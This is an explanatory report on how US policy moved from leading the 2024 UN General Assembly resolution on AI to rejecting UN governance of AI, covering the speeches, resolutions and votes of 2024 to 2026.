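# The US shift from leading the 2024 UN resolution on AI to rejecting UN governance of AI

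## What did the United States lead at the UN in 2024?

On 21 March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence (AI). The United States had written the text, negotiated it with most of the UN's members and put it forward with more than 120 co-sponsors. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025. That September, the US told the Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI. In February 2026 the US and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. How far US policy moved depends on what the Biden administration had agreed to, which was less than the speeches of 2024 suggest.

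### The two UN bodies and what consensus means

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, so states are not legally required to follow them. The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. It can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

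The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote. The procedure takes seconds. The official record, *63rd plenary meeting* (UN General Assembly, 2024), shows that the president asked whether he could assume that members wished to adopt the draft, and the Assembly then adopted it. A state that dislikes parts of a text may keep quiet because a vote would isolate it, or because the text places no burden on it. If it wants its doubts on record, it can make a statement explaining its position. Mexico tried to do this on 21 March but could not, because the president ruled that its request had come after he had closed the item, which Mexico's delegate disputed.

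Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, told reporters afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice". The members had let the text pass by consensus, which doesn't prove that they were all enthusiastic about it. Joining a consensus creates no legal duty, but it has some political weight because other governments can quote the text against a state that later departs from it.

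### The text of the March 2024 resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024) is mostly about development. Its central idea is that trustworthy AI can speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, and that badly made or misused AI can hold it back. These are 17 goals on poverty, health, education and other issues that UN members set for 2030. A definition in the preamble restricts the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain".

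The Assembly phrases most of its requests to states softly. It "encourages" them to develop domestic rules for AI in line with their own priorities. It also encourages testing before release, channels for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, watermarks or labels on AI-generated content where feasible, human oversight of automated decisions, and work against bias. None of these provisions sets a standard that a government could clearly fail. The European Union, whose AI Act bans some uses, and a country with no AI law could both claim to be in line with the resolution.

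The Assembly used the firmer "calls upon" for a few points. States should help developing countries gain access to AI through training, finance, infrastructure and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". They should also "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is the nearest the text comes to a prohibition, though each government decides for itself which systems it covers. The press report *United Nations adopts US-led resolution to safely develop AI* objected that there is no enforcement, and that China was meanwhile pressing ahead with rules requiring chatbots to follow "core socialist values".

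Only one paragraph of the resolution addresses companies. In it, the Assembly encourages them to obey applicable law and to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework from 2011. In the same paragraph, the Assembly encourages states to promote competition in the AI market.

The resolution is careful about the UN's own role. It says that existing UN agencies should keep working on AI "within their respective mandates and resources", and that discussion of governance should continue so that international approaches keep pace with the technology. It looks forward to a Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital policy that states were then negotiating. It also acknowledges that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on trustworthy AI, but it creates no institution for that purpose. *The UN General Assembly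 Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal analysis published for the American Society of International Law, finds that the resolution sets out goals and principles but contains no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no proposal for any form of international AI governance.

### How the US won its co-sponsors

*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2024) says the negotiations took nearly four months. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that US diplomats had engaged with more than 120 countries. A senior Biden official, speaking anonymously to reporters, described more than 40 hours of sessions and "lots of heated conversations" with adversaries, including Russia and China. The official added that the US had generally included most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba. These are US officials' accounts of their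 own diplomacy, but they fit the outcome, since none of the three countries asked for a vote and China co-sponsored the resolution.

The list of sponsors grew quickly shortly before adoption. The draft of 11 March names 55 states, including the US. Three days later, the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), put the number of co-sponsors at more than 60. In it, the US and its early partners appealed for more. By the morning of the adoption, the official record lists 123 sponsors once repeated names are removed, made up of the US and 122 others. Press reports often give 123 co-sponsors, and some accounts mistake the date on the draft for the date of adoption. Co-sponsoring goes further than staying silent, since a state has to put its name to the text. Russia did not co-sponsor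 the resolution, but China did, as did Paraguay, which would later be the only country to stand with the US.

### Why the Biden administration went to the General Assembly

Biden officials gave several reasons for taking AI to the UN. Their public reason was to include more countries. Earlier agreements had been made by small groups. The Group of Seven rich democracies had drawn up a code of conduct for AI developers, and 28 states and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023. Developing countries complained that they had been left out. Sullivan answered that the US had turned to the Assembly for "a truly global conversation". Thomas-Greenfield told delegates that they had the opportunity and the responsibility "to govern that technology rather than let it govern us".

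Another reason was leadership, which Sullivan linked to Biden's wish to restore the American position at the UN. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had instructed the government to lead the building of an international framework, and the resolution took the words "safe, secure and trustworthy" from it. A senior official quoted in FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* said the administration had tried to put the order's definitions into a document other countries could agree on. Congress was not close to passing a comprehensive AI law, while the EU was about to have one. A UN text in American terms was a way to shape the international discussion without waiting for Congress.

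In the same speech, Thomas-Greenfield also protected US interests by stating that the US understands technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. Developing countries secured that wording, but under the US reading it did not oblige the US to transfer technology to them.

### China's resolution of July 2024

China followed with a resolution on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July. The US supported the resolution but was not among the 28 states that first put it forward in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong,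 thanked Washington for its "positive role". The Chinese text reaffirms the American one, and Fu called the two complementary.

The US was willing to back a Chinese initiative in 2024, but it was also competing with China for the same audience. China's resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that appears almost word for word in the earlier US-led resolution. Fu used the occasion to attack a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. Fu also wanted to highlight a central role for the UN in AI governance. The two countries then set up rival "groups of friends" (informal clubs of interested states) at the UN, one led by the US and Morocco and the other by China and Zambia.

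### The Global Digital Compact and the American objections to it

Governments found it harder to agree on new institutions for AI. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, to propose how the world should govern the technology. In March 2024, four days after the Assembly adopted the US-led resolution, the group briefed governments on possible new institutions, including a scientific panel that would report every six months, a yearly meeting on AI governance, an AI office inside the UN secretariat and a global fund starting with $10 billion.

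The US answered with a confidential paper to other governments, which Lynch (2024) obtained and quoted at length in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. American diplomats wrote that any proposals for new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature". They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions and called the attempt "potentially counterproductive". They also warned that a new forum for debate might duplicate existing ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN gathering of governments, companies, engineers and activists. They wanted specialised agencies to do more instead, and suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at weather forecasting.

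The paper also explained how the US read the resolution that the Assembly had adopted a month earlier. The US accepted that the UN had a unique role in achieving consensus on AI policy, but denied that the resolution put the UN "at the center of multilateral AI work" or identified gaps for new UN agencies to fill. Chris Lu, the US ambassador who oversaw the Compact talks, made a milder version of this argument in public, telling Lynch that the aim was to strengthen existing UN bodies "rather than creating duplicative functions".

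Part of this was bureaucratic thrift, but there was also a more fundamental disagreement about who should make the rules for digital technology. The US and its allies favour the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, technical experts and civil society help to make them. China prefers a process driven by member states, and its diplomats wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Critics outside government had similar worries to those of the US. *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic affairs, warned that authoritarian states had long hoped to use the UN to spread their censored version of the internet. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council think tank told Lynch that the draft would concentrate governance functions in the Secretary-General's office, though he also praised its attention to human rights.

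On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact. In it they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. American diplomats had called both, among other proposals, premature in April 2024, but the Biden administration went along with them.

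The United States got its way on other points. The $10 billion fund had become a proposed $100 million fund in the April draft, and the final Compact only requested options on financing. The Compact, like the March resolution, covers only "the non-military domain". The boldest idea, which Guterres had floated in 2023, was an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It was never negotiated, and the US had no need to block it, because the UN advisory body's final report did not recommend such an agency for the time being. The report did leave open the possibility of an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew.

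Biden's diplomats objected to UN institutions for AI before the Trump administration did. They did so in private and had many of the same worries about duplication and central control. They also accepted the compromise that came out of the talks.

### Blinken at the Security Council

The last big American initiative came on 19 December 2024, a month before Biden left office, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. It was one of the signature events of the US's turn in the Council's rotating presidency. ABC News' *Blinken announces aid for Sudan and talks about AI risks at UN* interpreted the choice of topic as an attempt to find a little consensus in a Council deeply divided over Ukraine and Gaza. In a background note for the other members, the US asked how states could reduce the risks of AI while avoiding "a patchwork of global governance" that might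 hamper innovation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council.

Blinken went further towards binding rules than the March resolution or any other American statement that year. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he told Security Council members that they should use their collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". But he proposed no text or timetable, and the Council would do the enforcing. The US has a veto there, which makes it a much safer place for Washington than the General Assembly, where it has one vote in 193. Blinken also praised the vision behind the Global Digital Compact but didn't mention the panel or the dialogue, both of which Guterres had just urged states to set up swiftly.

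In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British representative, Kariuki, thanked the US for its leadership in AI governance. According to AccessWDUN (2024), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused the US of imposing rules on others that it did not follow itself, but agreed that AI must not dominate human beings.

### What the US kept outside the UN

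Much of what Blinken listed that day as American achievements had happened outside the UN. Leading US companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the Group of Seven turned these into its code of conduct. In November 2024, the US launched an international network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that work on shared methods for testing AI models. In these settings, the US could choose its partners, and technical people did most of the work.

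The US did not propose binding law on AI at the UN either. It did not reject such law in principle, since in 2024 it signed the first international treaty on AI, which commits ratifying states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use the technology. But that treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states.

The administration had its own instrument for military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles that the US drafted alone and then invited others to endorse. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by December. In March, Thomas-Greenfield hoped that the talks on the civilian resolution would serve as a model for conversations about military use. The US showed it was at least willing to have those conversations at the UN when it voted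 in the autumn for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain.

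## How did the Trump administration argue for its new position?

When the Trump administration first presented its views on AI abroad, it mainly complained about European regulation. Officials directed that complaint at the UN seven months later, and by then they had added new arguments.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. The summit was a successor to the British meeting on AI safety that had produced the Bletchley Declaration. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that Vance told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

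Vance's main argument was against regulation. *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, reprints a passage in which he said the world faced the prospect of a new industrial revolution, which would never come if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes his warning to foreign governments that were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the US would not accept this and it would be a terrible mistake for those countries too. One of his examples was the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, he objected to the law's "massive regulations" on how online platforms take down posts and police misinformation.

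Vance also said that AI must stay free of ideological bias. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025), he accused governments, businesses and non-profits of advancing "ahistorical social agendas through AI" and suppressing free speech. He also accused some authoritarian states of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services. He said hostile adversaries had used AI software to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and he promised to block such efforts "full stop", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* reprints a passage in which he told workers that AI would "never replace human beings" and would make workers more productive.

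The administration later used most of this in its case against the UN, but Vance wasn't making that case in Paris. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a supportive opinion piece, identified three audiences for the speech: the EU, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Press accounts mention no attack on the UN. According to R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised the speech, Vance called for "international regulatory regimes", as long as they helped AI to develop. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at that time.

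The US and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's nonbinding closing statement, which China, India and France signed. The signatories pledged to narrow digital divides and to make AI safe and trustworthy, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Much of that was already in the US's own resolution of March 2024. By declining, the administration showed that it would no longer join a broad statement on AI just because the text was harmless.

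### The AI Action Plan on international bodies

The administration first put the UN on a list of problems in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which came out on 23 July. The relevant passage is one paragraph and one instruction, under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names six bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies:

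- the United Nations
- the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies
- the Group of Seven
- the Group of Twenty, which brings together the largest economies
- the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications
- the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that manages the internet's domain names.

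The White House complained that "too many" of these efforts called for burdensome regulations, were vague codes of conduct that promoted "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The passage gives no examples and doesn't match any complaint to a particular body, so readers can't tell which complaints applied to the UN.

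The instruction to departments is milder than the heading. The White House told the State and Commerce Departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches to international AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The departments can do this only if the US keeps taking part in such bodies. The passage does not call for leaving any of the six bodies, and the instruction presupposes some kind of international AI governance.

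The US has a practical reason to stay in the ITU. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* reports that groups within the ITU have published more than 150 AI-related standards. If the US left, Chinese companies would have more freedom to shape the next ones. The article also notes that the Trump White House had not expressed support for the multistakeholder model that Biden's diplomats defended, and that the US had recently withdrawn again from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. So the administration was willing to leave UN agencies in general, but chose to compete inside them on AI.

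In an annotated copy of the Plan published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, the researcher Michael Depp called the passage "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". He wrote that the US had long been sceptical of letting bodies like the UN make enforceable rules for AI, especially on lethal autonomous weapons, and that it had proposed vague codes of conduct itself, such as its Political Declaration on military AI. Depp's reading fits the confidential paper of April 2024, in which Biden's diplomats called new UN panels and processes premature. It fits less well with the passage's inclusion of the OECD and the Group of Seven, groups of mostly like-minded states in which Washington had preferred to work. The first Trump administration had also endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019.

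In the rest of the Plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, the White House instead proposed that American companies export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warned that these countries would turn to US rivals if the US did not meet their demand. On export controls, it favoured agreements among willing states and wanted to avoid "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) finds opposition to Chinese influence throughout the Plan. At this stage the administration objected mostly to who shaped the rules and what they contained, and had not yet said that international bodies should make no rules.

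### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected UN governance of AI at a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea on 24 September 2025. Nine months earlier, Blinken had told the Council that it should help to enforce international norms.

Several earlier speakers had asked for more than discussion. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a legally binding ban by the following year on weapons that operate without human control. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework and independent auditing of AI systems. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke just before Kratsios and said the UN should play a central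 role in global AI governance.

Kratsios's speech is about 500 words long, with its conclusion in the middle. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will define economic growth, national security and competition between countries, and the administration's responsibility is to make sure that it benefits American citizens and safeguards their liberty.
2. Improper use of AI can weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states and reinforce "systems of political control and social engineering".
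3. The US already has an answer to these dangers in its own laws on privacy, civil liberties and transparency, and in the high standards of its commercial sector.
4. Broad overregulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest".
5. Fixations on social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" are ideological, and they stand in the way of using AI responsibly.
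6. A good future depends on free citizens, on statesmen who cooperate and on independent, sovereign nations. Bureaucratic management won't produce it.
7. The US therefore totally rejects efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI.

The administration had already made the point about innovation in Paris. The claim that central control is itself a danger was more important. Supporters of global rules argue that AI is too powerful to leave ungoverned, but Kratsios treated that power as a reason not to put AI under a central authority. He did not explain how a UN body could become a tool of tyranny. Presumably he worried that anyone who could license or monitor AI everywhere could also control what people say and build with it, and that authoritarian governments would share that power.

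His sixth point allows for cooperation between governments. He was objecting to institutions with authority over states, and he mentioned neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue, which were then a month old. The argument about centralised control applies much more directly to Panama's auditing proposal than to the Panel, whose 40 experts write assessments, or the Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments talk.

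Sources differ on the exact wording of Kratsios's statement. The UN's automatic transcript and its press summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, have him rejecting "centralized control in global governance", which suggests he might accept global governance that was not centralised. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and Axios (2025) have "centralized control and global governance", which is a broader rejection. Kratsios's later speeches support the broader version.

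Kratsios accepted that hostile or careless states could misuse AI, but he put existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, in the same category as "climate catastrophism". Earlier in the meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had told the Council that researchers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. Kratsios thanked Bengio for his briefing but did not address that claim, and he called the concern about existential risk ideological without arguing that it was wrong.

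He offered trade and partnership in place of UN governance. The US would establish American AI as the "global gold standard" and help allies and trading partners build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" with secure American technology, through an export programme and "dealmaking and diplomacy". He called on all the Council's members to do the same. Russia had different doubts about the meeting. Its delegate questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that the Council had too many Western members.

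### The restatement in New Delhi

Kratsios made the case again in February 2026, at greater length and to an audience that included many developing countries, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He dropped the qualification about centralised control and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He presented this as a position the administration had already stated many times. He also named the UN's Global Dialogue as an example of the "many international forums" that maintain a "general atmosphere of fear".

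At the Security Council, Kratsios had argued against international control of AI, which did not explain why the US should also oppose bodies that have no powers. He addressed this in New Delhi, telling governments not to join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In effect, he was dismissing bodies without powers as a waste of time and objecting to the rest because they take decisions away from nations. He did not consider whether a body without powers could still do something useful, such as giving governments a shared account of the evidence.

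Kratsios also argued that governance should stay national because AI policy has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and so "must be local". He still supported some regulation, favouring rules for particular sectors and uses, and said that the public would not trust AI without frameworks that protect its interests. He wanted Congress to write a national framework that would protect children and workers, among others.

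He made an economic argument to developing countries, saying that a focus on "speculative risks" protects companies that are already dominant and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation for abundance but was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. He then announced help with what he saw as the two barriers for developing countries, money and technical skill. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would finance purchases of American AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. China had made its own offer to the same countries at the Security Council, where Ma promised them 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy.

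Kratsios said in the speech that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, with infrastructure, data, models and policies under national control. American companies would supply much of that technology: "They build it; it's yours." He said that the US was not imposing global standards or trying to lock in customers, but the AI Action Plan had called for the US to drive adoption of American AI standards throughout the world. The administration seems to reconcile these positions by expecting countries to accept American standards when they choose American products. Governments that worry about depending on a foreign supplier may not find this very reassuring.

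Although the administration rejected global governance of AI at the summit, it signed the closing text, the Delhi Declaration, along with 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls this noteworthy after the US refused to sign in Paris. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the position sound less absolute. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but also said that US officials were talking to allies about coordinating their responses to certain national security threats.

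### Trump's offer on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the US would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that nearly every country belongs to this treaty, which forbids them to develop biological weapons. The treaty has never had a system for checking that they comply. Trump added, "Hopefully the UN can play a constructive role" (dwkcommentaries, *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*).

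Trump made the offer in a speech that was otherwise hostile to the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR 2025) describes nearly an hour of boasts and grievances in which he sought common cause only on biological weapons. He gave no details. Some on his own side thought he was contradicting himself. *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban*, published in The New American, a magazine that opposes the UN, contrasted the proposal with his attack on "destructive globalism" in the same speech.

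Strictly speaking, Trump and Kratsios did not contradict each other. Kratsios objected to international bodies governing AI, while Trump wanted governments to use AI to enforce a ban on something else. Trump's plan was close to what Kratsios called the "cooperation of statesmen", because states had joined the ban voluntarily, the US would lead the work, and the UN would play a supporting role.

The two positions are harder to reconcile in the details of how the system would work. If it flagged a laboratory as suspicious, the accused government would want to know who built the system, what data it uses, how often it is wrong and who decides what happens next. If only the US could answer, other countries would have little reason to trust the system. If the treaty's members settled these questions together, they would be writing international rules for an AI system. Those rules, and the international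 body that would probably have to administer them, would be a form of global AI governance, limited to a single purpose.

The speeches are also in tension on risk. Trump was worried about man-made pathogens, one of the main dangers raised by people who fear catastrophes involving AI. The White House's AI Action Plan also warns that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens. It proposes screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA, and working with allies to get other countries to do the same. The administration was therefore ready to act internationally on a possible catastrophe when it saw the threat as coming from hostile people, but it scorned the idea that AI itself might be the threat.

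American diplomats followed up but gave few details. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, predicted that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements". In December the US held an event on the proposal in Geneva, alongside the treaty's meetings. CBW Events, which reports on those meetings, saw the attendance of Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as a sign of high-level political attention but noted that many aspects were unresolved. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, by a specialist on the treaty, was more sceptical, arguing that a serious initiative should by then have produced concept notes or a working paper. Fluegel thought that the treaty's members should worry less about the details and use the political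 opening while it lasted. Because the proposal was still so vague, the administration had not yet had to choose between a system run by the US alone and one that other countries could inspect and correct.

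## How has the United States acted on its position at the UN?

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, as governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact. This was an early chance for the Trump administration to act on its views, a month after the White House published the AI Action Plan and a month before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, but the US did not ask for a vote.

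### The resolution creating the Panel and the Dialogue

The rules for both bodies are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, and they can also publish briefs on particular themes. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe the evidence about a risk but should not tell governments which policy to adopt.

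To choose the members, the Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria, gives "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate, and recommends a list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. Governments therefore do not pick the members one by one. The list has to balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development. Members may not work for the UN, and candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence. No more than two members may share an employer or a nationality, so the US, which leads the world in AI, has the same two-seat limit as every other country.

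The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its topics include safety, human rights, open-source models, gaps in capacity between countries, and how national rules can work together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

One provision goes a little further than discussion, requiring the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The understandings would not be law, but someone who fears that the UN will gradually gain power over AI could reasonably cite this provision.

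The Assembly limited both bodies to the non-military domain, as the US had done in its own resolution of March 2024. It told the UN secretariat to support them from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the resolution on these bodies, though some accounts confuse it with the March 2024 resolution and call it US-sponsored.

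The US allowed the General Assembly to create by consensus the same two AI bodies that an American delegate would call an overreach less than six months later. It did force a vote that day on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports statements on the AI resolution from Iraq, for a large group of developing countries, and from Denmark, for the European Union, but none from the US. That press summary is not a word-for-word record, so it may have omitted a short American remark. Perhaps the administration, which generally disliked such bodies, had not yet instructed its diplomats to vote against them.

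### The votes on military AI

The UN launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September, which CSIS notes was the day after Kratsios's speech to the Security Council. American diplomats then took his message to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. In its statement of 27 October, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive".

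On 6 November the committee voted on L.46, a draft resolution on AI in the military domain. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports 166 votes in favour and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. The US, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against. The US had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, when Biden was president, so this is the clearest case of the US changing its vote on the same subject.

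The draft encouraged states to work on the opportunities and problems of military AI at every level from national to global, but it did not restrict any weapon. It also set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, which the UN's disarmament office would summarise for the Assembly that autumn.

The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It objected that L.46 "risks starting down" a path towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", though it did not claim that the resolution itself asserted such control. It also argued that trying to decide the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It said the US military did not need UN guidance because it had been the first in the world to issue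 a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI in military operations.

This argument is about where talks might lead, and it has some basis in the text. The agenda for Geneva included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", so states could use the meeting to argue for new rules. But an informal exchange of views cannot impose rules on anyone, and a state that takes part can argue against them.

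The US delegation thanked the sponsors for consulting it and welcomed talks with other countries on military AI "outside the UN". It was less strict about cybersecurity. In the same statement, it joined the consensus on a cybersecurity resolution and accepted a new UN mechanism, provided the mechanism did not add exorbitant costs.

The full General Assembly adopted L.46 on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the same five states voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. No NATO member other than the United States voted against it or abstained.

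The US voted against two related resolutions that day. In one, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain and France, which also have nuclear weapons, voted no as well, so the US vote is weaker evidence of the administration's particular views on AI. In the other, the Assembly called for further work towards an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and Britain and France did not vote against it.

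### The vote on the Panel's members

By February 2026 Guterres had a list of 40 names. Newsday reports that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. The list included two Americans: Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. It also included two Chinese experts and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

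The General Assembly could have appointed the AI panel's members without a vote on 12 February, but the US requested one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the US and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, she said the US would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the Panel in a "non-transparent way".

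Most of this was an objection to the Panel's existence, although the Assembly was voting only on its members. Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which in theory leaves room for one the US could accept, but the rest of her speech gave little sign of what that would look like. Her point about procedure was narrower and more relevant to the vote. The Secretary-General had published his criteria, but member states saw only one list, which they had to accept or reject as a whole.

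Several delegations answered her:

- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. It said that developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance.
- Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, argued that AI creates a degree of interdependence that no state can govern alone, and offered to host the Panel's first meeting in person.
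- Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and a group of other countries that included Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea.
- China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.
- Mexico praised the balance of the list and regretted the vote on it.

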